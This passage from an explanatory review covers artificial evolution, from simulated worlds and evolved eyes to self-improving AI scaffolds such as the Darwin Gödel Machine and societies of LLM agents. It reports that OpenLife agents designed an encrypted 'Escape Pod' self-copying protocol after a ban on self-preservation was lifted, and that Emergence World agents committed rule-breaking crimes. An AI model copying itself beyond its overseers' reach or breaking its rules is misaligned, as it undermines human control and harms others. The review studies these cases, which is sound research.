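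This comparison does not rule out that larger worlds do better simply because they offer more chances to discover mining. A 512 × 512 world has the area of sixteen 128 × 128 worlds. If mining had a one-in-four chance of being discovered in each small world, the chance that it would be discovered in at least one of the sixteen is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%. In a single connected world, one discovery can spread everywhere. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that larger populations try more mutations and are less likely to die out first.

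Other tests support this explanation. Starting a 256 × 256 world with between 128 and 8,192 agents made no clear difference to mining, because the population soon settled at the number the resources could support. Starting with more biomass in the same area produced larger populations and more reliable mining.

World size also affected which networks could succeed. On the 256 × 256 beach, every population with a one-layer network died out, as did half of those with a larger, three-layer network. On the 512 × 512 beach, populations with either network mined consistently. An experimenter who tried only the smaller world might have concluded that these networks were unsuitable.

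### Agents that can see

To test vision, the researchers moved the agents to an open ocean and gave some of them a view of the surrounding 7 × 7 cells. In 512 × 512 worlds, populations with vision averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind ones. Sighted agents spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, while blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. A 3 × 3 view helped little, and a 9 × 9 view was about as good as 7 × 7.

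The evidence that vision produced skilled predators is weaker. In the same worlds, sighted agents attacked about a third as often as blind ones and killed about 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. In the 128 × 128 worlds, however, blind agents killed slightly more per attack than sighted ones. An attack kills every agent in a 3 × 3 square, and blind agents sometimes crowded together, so a high number of kills per attack can result from crowding instead of aim.

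### Eyes that evolved for a task

Walsman's agents could evolve ways to use a sense, but not the sense itself. *What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025), a *Science Advances* study by researchers at MIT, Lund University and elsewhere, made the eye part of the genome. One group of genes sets the number of eyes, their placement and their field of view. Another controls the light-sensitive cells, the pupil and the lens, and a third controls the neural network's size and memory. Together they allow about 10^20 designs.

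Each agent learns from scratch by reinforcement learning for up to a million steps, and offspring do not inherit network weights. The agent receives rewards for making progress and reaching the goal, and penalties for hitting walls or choosing poison. The researchers then score the trained agent on the same task, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the scores of 16 agents to choose the next 16 designs.

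Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* states that the creatures had no instructions. That is a fair description of the eyes, since nobody told the algorithm what a good eye looks like. But the researchers decided what the eyes were for and scored every agent on it, so they imposed selection, unlike in the Kempner experiments.

In both main tasks, agents started with one eye that had one light-sensitive cell. The first task was to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. Early on, some agents had many single-celled eyes spread around the body, much like an insect's compound eye. By generation 50, most had seven widely spaced eyes with four cells each, and this wide coverage helped them in the maze. In the second task, agents had to tell food from similar-looking poison. They evolved two forward-facing, camera-like eyes with 225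 cells each, which gave them the fine detail that helped to identify food.

The January 2025 preprint of *What if Eye...?* described the maze eyes as compound-type. The published paper instead compares them to the unusual eyes of strepsipterans, parasitic insects whose eyes have several light-sensitive cells in each unit. It suggests that ordinary compound eyes were outcompeted because the simulation left out some of their advantages, such as neurons that pool signals from neighbouring units. This weakens the statement in Lund University's release that the artificial evolution produced "the same results as in real life".

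### How the lenses arose

For the lens experiment, Tiwary and colleagues kept the two-eyed body from the food task and at first let only the pupil evolve. A narrower pupil gives a sharper image but lets in much less light, since halving the radius cuts the light to a quarter. The pupils shrank until the eyes were close to pinholes, and performance levelled off because the images were too dark.

At generation 30, the researchers let the genome also change the shape of a transparent element in front of the eye and how strongly it bends light. A 4 × 4 array of numbers determines the shape. Performance dipped at first because the new shapes were random. Over the next 20 generations the elements became slightly convex, and then they developed into focusing lenses. The pupils could now stay wide without blurring the image, and by generation 130 the agents found food reliably. The algorithm scored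 agents only on the food task, not on lens quality.

### Sharper eyes and larger networks

Tiwary and colleagues also varied the sharpness of the eyes and the size of the network directly, so these results show which designs work, not a path that evolution took. They found that performance rose with the number of network parameters, N, roughly as N^0.69 for the maze, N^0.74 for finding food, and N^0.59 for a version in which the food and poison moved. By these formulas, doubling the network multiplies performance by about 1.6, 1.7 and 1.5, respectively. These multiples are somewhat uncertain because the paper also describes the relation in terms of error.

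These gains appeared only when the eyes also became sharper. With blurry eyes, performance reached a limit that a larger network could not raise. For a given network size, sharper eyes eventually brought little further benefit. The food task required the sharpest eyes. In tasks that depend on motion, a memory of earlier images could partly make up for a smaller network.

### What the design space had already allowed

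Everything that evolves in a simulation was possible under its rules, so that alone does not make a result trivial. A more useful question is how much of the result someone could have predicted from the list of things that could change.

*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) reviews an experiment by John Long and colleagues on why ancient fish evolved backbones. Their swimming robots had a genome of two numbers that together set the stiffness of the tail. The experiment could test whether a stiffer tail improved swimming, but because only stiffness could evolve, no run could have produced a fin or a second tail. Long's team acknowledged that the experiment left open the conditions under which vertebrae might evolve.

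The eye study allowed far more designs, but the researchers still supplied the list of parts. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* explains that they made the elements of a camera, including sensors, lenses and apertures, available to evolution. The ancestor's eye had no lens, but the researchers introduced the raw material for one at generation 30, and selection then shaped it into something that focused light. The extra eyes were more of a part the ancestor already had. The project's website, *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence* (2025), describes creating new forms of artificial agents, which is true of their shapes. By the stricter definition of a new type, the study mainly shows which available designs suit which tasks. That is still informative, since the researchers tested only about 3,200 of the 10^20 designs.

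The Kempner miners are tuned copies by the same definition, because only their weights changed. But their behaviour was new and harder to predict from the rules. No action or gene specified mining, which benefited agents only after thousands of them had died on land and left their biomass there. Predation was less surprising because the researchers had supplied an attack that killed at once and a rule that left the victim's resources on the ground. Polyworld also had built-in actions for attacking and mating, but not for flocking.

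Sims's creatures are better candidates for new types, since mutation could add body parts and connections, although Sims defined the kinds of part. New structure can also appear without a gene for it. Winfield describes work in which Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on a small artificial retina. When selection rewarded performance alone, the networks did not divide into modules. When it also favoured fewer connections, they divided into modules without any new kind of part, and then adapted faster to new tasks.

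A larger design space does not guarantee more complex results either. Lu and colleagues proved that, in a world of unlimited size, JaxLife's robots could carry out any computation, and they programmed some by hand to patrol an area or carry agents. The evolved agents, however, used robots mainly to help produce food.

In all these worlds, agents also cannot evolve a new way of getting copied, as Tierra's parasites did. A Kempner agent reproduces by choosing an action, and the simulation makes the copy. A mutation can change when the agent chooses that action, but not how the copying works.

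## Evolving the design of AI systems

In the Kempner worlds, random noise determined how an offspring's network differed from its parent's. An LLM agent that writes software can make such changes deliberately, because its own scaffold is also software. The population then consists of working AI systems, and each change is an attempt to improve one.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a problem solver that changes its own code once it has proved that the change will help. For most changes to an AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. An extra testing tool, for example, may help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test instead of a proof. It makes the change and then measures how many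 programming problems the new agent can solve.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The heritable unit is the agent's scaffold, which is written in Python. The language model inside the scaffold never changes during a run. The researchers kept the first agent simple so that any progress would be easy to see. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool could only show or overwrite whole files.

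The system keeps an archive, a stored collection of earlier variants from which it can draw new parents. At the start, the archive contains only the first agent. Each round begins with a random draw of a parent, weighted by α, the share of test problems that an agent solves, and n, the number of working offspring it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the problems and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves a fifth of them and also has no offspring (0.047). Once the better agent has nine offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

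A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then looks for a weakness in the parent. It receives the parent's code, the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve, and the tests that decide whether an answer is correct. It picks one general improvement and describes it as a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change to its own code to produce the offspring. Since o1 sees the tests, this step could have led to agents with answers written into their code. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to avoid changes that suit only one project, and they found no stored answers when they inspected the agents' logs and code.

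The system first tests the offspring on ten problems, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, the offspring attempts another 50. On the harder of the two benchmarks, agents that solve more than 40% of these and rank among the top two attempt 140 more.

Any offspring that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it does worse than its parent. About half of the 80 new agents in the main run met this standard. The system never deletes an archived agent, so after broken offspring are excluded, agents differ only in their chances of becoming a parent. Those chances depend on a benchmark score, which makes this imposed selection.

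### Results and ablations

The harder benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the project's code so that tests it cannot see will pass. The other benchmark, Polyglot, contains shorter exercises in several programming languages. When tested on Polyglot, the agents used a cheaper model, OpenAI's o3-mini, but Claude still wrote the changes to the scaffold.

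Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. On the 50 Polyglot exercises used to guide selection, it rose from 14% to 38%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the whole Polyglot benchmark, the share rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. When an agent ranks first on a small set of problems, part of its score probably comes from luck or from a good fit with those particular problems.

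The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at a problem and called a language model again to choose the best one. It scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial agents. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of the money went on testing, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems with Claude cost about $350.

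Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its problems could be solved. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). An OpenAI audit released in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The first agent and its descendants faced the same faulty tests, so the rise of 30 points is still good evidence of improvement, but the best agent's 50% score is a poor guide to how well it would do at programming in general.

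The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

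The version that always modifies the latest working agent comes close to design without selection. The language models still proposed deliberate improvements, but each working offspring replaced its parent, whatever its score. This version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Always modifying the highest scorer instead gained about 20 points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. Deliberate changes therefore did little good here without selection to separate the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

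Letting weaker agents become parents added another ten points on SWE-bench. Scores in the best agent's line of descent fell twice, at rounds 4 and 56, before later changes more than made up for the losses. A rule that always picked the top scorer would probably have abandoned that line.

The version in which the first agent writes every change tests whether agents also become better at improving agents. It achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so most of the progress did not require agents to get better at this, though the rest may have.

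These comparisons are somewhat uncertain. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the runs with a fixed modifier or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give only one result for each ablation. The near-total failure of the version without an archive on both benchmarks is unlikely to be luck, but the ten-point differences are less certain.

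### What is inherited and who writes the changes

Other systems also use language models to propose changes, but they differ in what they copy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that evolves programs to solve a problem the user chooses. The user describes the problem and provides a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. Two of Google's Gemini models then write new versions of earlier programs. The faster model suggests many changes, and the more capable one suggests fewer but better ones.

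AlphaEvolve evolves a population of programs, and the agent that modifies them is not part of that population. Selection is also stricter than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, top-ranked programs return to the database. To stop the programs from becoming too similar, AlphaEvolve can keep them in separate groups, called islands, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

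AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for that case, which dated from 1969. It improved on the best known solution to about 20% of more than 50 open mathematical problems. It also sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips.

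These are the company's own claims, although outsiders can check the mathematics. The feedback they describe from AlphaEvolve to the models that drive it is also rather weak, because faster training saves money and time but makes Gemini better at proposing programs only if Google uses the savings to build a better model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not seem to depend on Google's models.

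People still do much of the work in AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide the system towards valid solutions. If the evaluator accepts useless programs, the system will produce more of them, so writing the evaluator is part of the design.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine copies and changes scaffolds, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but chooses parents differently. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They therefore judge each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is the fraction of its tests that the clade has passed.

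Suppose agent A solves 25 of 50 problems, and its two offspring solve 10 each. Agent B solves only 20, but its two offspring solve 27 and 28. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be nearly twice as likely to choose A as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools each clade's results, which gives A 45 out of 150, or 30%, and B 75 out of 150, or 50%, so it would favour B. To allow for chance, it draws a random success rate for each clade that is plausible given the results so far, and picks the clade with the highest draw. This means clades with few results can still be picked.

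The correlation between this estimate and an agent's long-term potential was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with between 0.27 and 0.44 for the measures used by two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new system also tests agents on one problem at a time, so it can stop testing an unpromising agent early. Its best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench problems in the experiment, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the earlier systems. Wang and colleagues report that the new system needed 2.38 times less processor time. This saving is more impressive than the lead in accuracy, especially since one of the other systems ran into repeated errors partway through.

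In AIDE², the evolving agent does AI research, such as finding ways to make training more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent proposes changes to its own code, tests modified versions on a set of research tasks, and keeps the changes that do best on evaluations it cannot see. In the next round, it edits the accepted version. In eight days without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements, including a new way of choosing which experiments to pursue and a memory that compresses the agent's growing record of its work.

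Srikanth and colleagues report that the strongest version matched or beat a leading human-built research agent, and that the gains carried over to tasks and domains outside the run. Hidden evaluations make it harder for an agent to tune its code to the test, but hundreds of choices based on the same hidden score can still favour whatever raises that score, so the tests on unfamiliar tasks are more convincing. All five researchers work for Weco AI, the company that develops AIDE², so an independent replication would be valuable.

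| System | What offspring inherit | What writes the changes | How the system chooses what to build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | The parent agent, after o1 picks the improvement | Any archived agent, with better odds for high scorers that have few offspring |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | The parent agent | The results of an agent and its descendants |
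| AIDE² | A research agent's code | The agent itself | The latest accepted version |
| AlphaEvolve | A program that solves the user's problem | Gemini models outside the population | High-scoring programs in a varied database |

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent as evolving "on the fly" because it rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. This counts as learning rather than evolution, unless later agents inherit the revised tools and some versions are copied more than others.

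### How fast each kind of evolution adapts

The Darwin Gödel Machine has features of both Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. An agent changes its code in response to its own failures, its offspring inherit the change, and the system tests many variants. Lo and Zhao use their two-action model to calculate how much each of these features can speed up evolution.

As before, p is the chance that the first action succeeds, and f is the fraction of a lineage that takes it. If each successful individual leaves m offspring, the lineage multiplies by mf when the first action succeeds and by m(1 − f) when the second does. Its average growth, measured in logarithms, is

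p ln(mf) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − f))

Subtracting this from its highest value, at f = p, gives the earlier formula for lost growth, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The number of offspring, m, cancels out, leaving the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

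If p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the regret is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or 0.376 − 0.183, which is about 0.19 nats. The lineage's growth factor per generation is then typically e^−0.19, or about 82%, of what it would be with the best f. After ten generations, the lineage is typically about a seventh of the size it could have been.

To compare the speeds of the three kinds of evolution, Lo and Zhao suppose that p changes once and then stays at its new value. A small share q of the population already has the new best f, and the rest still have the old one. Each kind of evolution then reduces the population's regret in a different way.

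Under Darwinian evolution, the better lineage has an advantage, Δ, equal to the regret of the old f in the new environment. In the long run, regret falls at a rate of 2Δ per generation. The factor of two appears because, near the best value, halving the error in f cuts regret to about a quarter. Adaptation takes longer if the better lineage starts out rare. If p moves from 0.4 to 0.6, Δ is 0.081, and each tenfold reduction in the lineage's starting share, q, adds about 28 generations. If q is zero, the population never adapts, since the model leaves out mutation.

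Under Lamarckian evolution, each generation's learning also closes a fraction λ of the gap between the lagging lineage's f and the best lineage's. Regret then falls at a long-run rate of −2 ln(1 − λ). The expected time to reach a given target stays below a fixed limit, no matter how rare the better lineage was at the start.

Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The lagging lineage makes n variants, each of which closes a random fraction (between 0 and ρ) of the gap. An outside evaluator keeps the variant closest to the best f, and that variant then learns as before. The search raises the long-run rate by 2G, where G is the average of −ln(1 − u) and u is the fraction of the gap that the best variant closes.

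The search always makes agent-directed evolution faster than Lamarckian evolution in this model. Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). With p moving from 0.4 to 0.6, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If f is 0.5 and the new p is 0.8, the threshold is about 17.5%. Below the threshold, learning can slow adaptation in the long run because it makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection before the better lineage has taken over.

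Lo and Zhao simulated the move from 0.4 to 0.6 200,000 times, with λ at 0.1, ρ at 0.5, and one individual in 10,000 adapted at the start:

| Kind of evolution | Average generations to remove 99% of the regret |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 2 variants | 4.9 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 |

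Extra variants soon bring little benefit. Making ten per generation instead of one saves just over two generations, but it takes about 39 variants in total instead of six. Because no variant can close more than half the gap here, even an unlimited number per generation would less than double the long-run rate with one. If a single variant could close the whole gap, G would equal 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit, from 1 with one variant to 2.9 with ten and 5.2 with a hundred.

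If variants cost money, there is a best number to make. Lo and Zhao measure the long-run cost of adapting by dividing the cost of a generation by the rate of adaptation. With the same settings, this cost is lowest with three variants if each one costs a tenth as much as a generation's learning. Testing is expensive in a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it may do better with a few good proposals than with many hasty ones.

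The table makes search look more powerful than it is. With one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so choice cannot explain the drop from 22 generations to 6.2. The number drops because the lineage gets a second step, which always goes in the right direction and closes a quarter of the gap on average, compared with a tenth for learning. Choosing among ten variants explains only the further drop to 3.9.

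Real changes are much less reliable than that. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code properly, and unselected changes hardly raised scores. The model is more useful for showing what the speeds depend on than for predicting how fast such a system will improve. The model also assumes the evaluator has the right target. Lo and Zhao show that if the target is wrong, more variants only bring the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner.

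### What is new if the language model stays fixed

These runs produce new types by the structural definition. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had no separate step for comparing solutions, and no change to its settings would have added one. Its descendants made several attempts and used another language model call to judge them. The memory that AIDE² added to itself is also new structure.

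These features may not be new. Zhang and colleagues list memory, self-reflection and debate between models among the components that people had already built into agents by hand, and the language models that wrote the changes were probably trained on descriptions of many such designs. In the eye study, the researchers supplied the parts for evolution to combine, while in these runs many of the parts probably came from the training data. The runs are therefore better evidence that selection can find a useful combination of known ideas than that it can produce new ones.

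Swapping the language model after a run helps to show what the evolved scaffold contributed. Zhang and colleagues put different models into both the first scaffold and the best evolved one:

| Benchmark | Language model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
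| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

In the first scaffold, the newer Claude did no better on SWE-bench than the older one, but in the evolved scaffold it scored 9.5 points higher. The evolved scaffold evidently let it use abilities that went unused in the first. The points therefore cannot be divided into a fixed number from the scaffold and the rest from the model.

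The Polyglot results are less encouraging. The evolved scaffold raised the score of either version of Claude by only about one point, although Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. Claude 3.5 in the unevolved scaffold also scored slightly higher than o3-mini did after 80 rounds of evolution. The evolved scaffold probably made up for weaknesses that o3-mini had and Claude did not.

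However, the evolved scaffolds also helped on a benchmark they had not evolved on. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the one evolved on Polyglot did. The Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score less, from 20% to 24.5%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can achieve. They also fixed the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, so an agent could get better at writing changes but could not alter the process that selected among them. Similarly, a Kempner agent could not alter the copying process.

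Newer systems relax some of these limits. One limit is the fixed benchmark. Once agents have learned everything that a test can distinguish, better and worse versions get the same score and improvement stalls. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a team's method meant to avoid this problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a system called Hyperagents that can modify itself and also edit the procedure it uses to do so.

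Some systems no longer keep the language model fixed. *RSI-Anything* (2026) describes ScienceBuddy, which combines scaffold improvements with training the model by reinforcement learning. If later versions receive the retrained weights, they inherit what earlier versions learned, and the lineage may gain abilities that the original model could not have shown with any scaffold.

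## Societies of language-model agents, and which of them evolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each agent alone, on a fixed set of problems. Other researchers put groups of LLM agents into a shared world where they can talk, trade and steal, and some accounts describe these societies as evolving. Whether they evolve by Lewontin's conditions depends on how individuals differ, what their offspring inherit, and which individuals leave more copies, and in some of these worlds agents have no offspring.

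### Strategies passed between generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment that meets the conditions. The agents played the donor game, in which one agent gives away some of its units and the recipient gets twice that amount. If two agents hold 10 units each and one gives 5, their total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor now has 5 and the recipient 20. Giving therefore makes the group richer, but an agent that takes without giving ends up richer than the rest. Donors could see how a recipient had recently treated others, so they could refuse to give to stingy agents.

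After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived and new agents replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies before writing its own. The heritable unit is a written strategy, a language model supplies the variation, and the experimenters select agents by wealth. Inheritance is looser than in Tierra, since a new agent reads several strategies and can ignore them all, but the conditions for evolution require only some resemblance between parents and offspring.

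Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which beat groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, only the Claude groups benefited. Scores varied between runs of the same model. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The design is still instructive because selecting the agents with the most resources can favour free riders, so cooperation could last only if donors kept stingy agents from accumulating resources.

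### TerraLingua

In later work, agents decide for themselves when to reproduce. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world of 50 × 50 cells that starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and can live for at most 100 time steps. At each step, it reads a description of its surroundings, messages from its neighbours and a short note it wrote to itself one step earlier. It then chooses an action, such as moving, giving or taking energy, or reproducing.

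Agents can also make artifacts, which are pieces of text left in a cell. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy them, and an artifact can outlast the agent that made it. All the agents run on the same language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose weights never change.

Offspring inherit a personality, which is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 for traits such as openness, honesty and dominance. Each number has a 50% chance of mutating, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The founders' numbers are spread evenly over the range, so their variance is 1/3, and mutation adds 0.5 × 0.3², or 0.045, to the variance in their offspring. Heredity is therefore strong, with a correlation between founders and their offspring of about √(0.333/0.378), or 0.94, ignoring the limits at −1 and 1.

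Reproduction uses energy, so selection is emergent, as in the Kempner worlds. The researchers call it "extrinsic" because the simulator fixes the rules of mutation and reproduction, but those rules are also fixed in the Kempner worlds.

TerraLingua's agents can therefore evolve by natural selection. It is less clear that they did. The most direct evidence would be a trait whose average moved the same way in run after run, but the main results concern how long populations lasted and what they wrote. The researchers tested eight versions of the world, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps for each. These are the averages for six of them:

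| Version | Difference from the core version | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, plus long memory | 419 | 3.70 |
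| Inert | Agents cannot perceive existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

A population that lasts 1,671 steps must include a chain of at least 17 agents, each born before the previous one died, so selection had some time to work in the core version. It had almost no time in the creative version, where agents wrote a great deal, neglected food and hardly ever reproduced, and the populations ended at about the time the founders would have died of old age.

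Agents were more aggressive and territorial in the abundance version than in any other, except the inert version when individual agents are compared. The researchers take this as a sign that scarcity promotes cooperation. But the abundance version also gave agents a longer memory, so it should be compared with the long-memory version, not the core one. Survival times also varied widely between runs, and with only five runs per version, chance could have strongly affected the results.

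### What accumulates in TerraLingua

A single run can produce thousands of artifacts. To analyse them, the researchers used Claude models as an "AI Anthropologist", which reads the logs without affecting the run. It labels what agents and groups did, scores each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5, and infers which earlier artifacts each one drew on. In one core run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and later to a master plan that also used maps of food.

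The longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts in the core version and 102 in the abundance version. In the inert version, where agents could not read one another's artifacts, chains stayed short. This also suggests that the Anthropologist did not link texts just because they looked alike, since it should then have found long chains in the inert version too.

The artifacts themselves are arguably evolving. Text passes from one to the next, agents change it, and some artifacts have many more descendants than others. It is unclear whether they have more because of their content. An artifact near food will have more readers than one in an empty corner, whatever it says, and that advantage is luck unless later versions share it.

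None of this seems to require evolution among the agents. One version removed the personality traits, so agents could no longer inherit any differences in traits. Its artifacts scored 0.68 on a measure of complexity based on vocabulary, grammar and the predictability of the text, the same as the core version's.

Some of the social findings are weaker than they look. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read an artifact made there, compared with 6% of agents outside it. But the researchers identified the communities partly by who exchanged artifacts, and gave each exchange ten times the weight of a message. Part of the gap therefore comes from how they defined the communities.

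### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had memories, budgets, websites and social media accounts, but no assigned task. The language model behind each agent keeps nothing from one session to the next. At the start of each session, the agent reads files it wrote earlier about who it is and how it should act, and it can revise them for the next session.

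Text thus passes from session to session with changes, somewhat like inheritance. But each session has one successor, however good or bad its revisions, so no version leaves more copies than another. The project reports no offspring, and by the earlier definitions this process is learning.

The original plan included unequal survival. Each agent had $600, every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out would die. No agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day, which removed even that form of selection. The agents' first outside income came when one called sami sold a book of its essays for $5.

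The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere once a group had confirmed that the agent's host computer had failed. Replacing a lost agent with a single copy would only continue the same lineage. If two copies survived and became different, the agents would be reproducing, and the system could begin to evolve if some variants were copied more than others.

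The six agents' behaviour did change. At first, nearly all their messages on Discord, a chat service, were replies. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or replication, and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The number of spontaneous messages then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from any change that emerged by itself.

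The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart between early April and mid-May. The agents ran on four different language models, which may explain some of this. Two agents used the same version of Claude and two used the same version of Gemini, so comparing the agents within each pair would show how much they diverged for other reasons.

### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a New York startup, ran larger societies for shorter periods. *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, is the company's own account of its first study. Five worlds of ten agents each ran for 15 days. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every world, and only the language model differed. Agents had to earn energy to survive and could change the rules if 70% approved. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents' 120 or so tools included punching, intimidation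 and arson.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All ten died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All ten died in about four days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |

The Gemini and Grok worlds both averaged about 46 crimes a day, and their totals differ so much because the Grok world ended early. The Claude world was peaceful, but its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which Emergence AI itself describes as a rubber stamp.

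These figures come from one run per world, which the company chose as representative. It reports that it ran each version "several times" with similar overall patterns, but it gives neither the number of runs nor the range of results. Without the range, nobody can tell whether the gap between 352 and 683 crimes reflects a difference between the models or ordinary variation between runs. Adrian Kosowski, a computer scientist at another AI company, gave a similar warning about single runs in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. In *Emergence World*, the company's paper on the study, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) announce the release of its prompts, logs and configurations, which should help outsiders check the results.

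The company also has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells businesses AI agents and software for coordinating them. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues in Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* that language models' own safeguards cannot make them predictable, and that they need a separate layer of mathematically verified controls. The company sells such infrastructure, so it stands to gain from that conclusion. This is a good reason to want independent runs, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

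Live Science reports the researchers' view that the agents had time to "evolve distinct personality traits". The agents did not evolve by Lewontin's conditions, because the company's account describes no offspring. Deaths changed which agents were present, but evolution under those conditions also requires reproduction.

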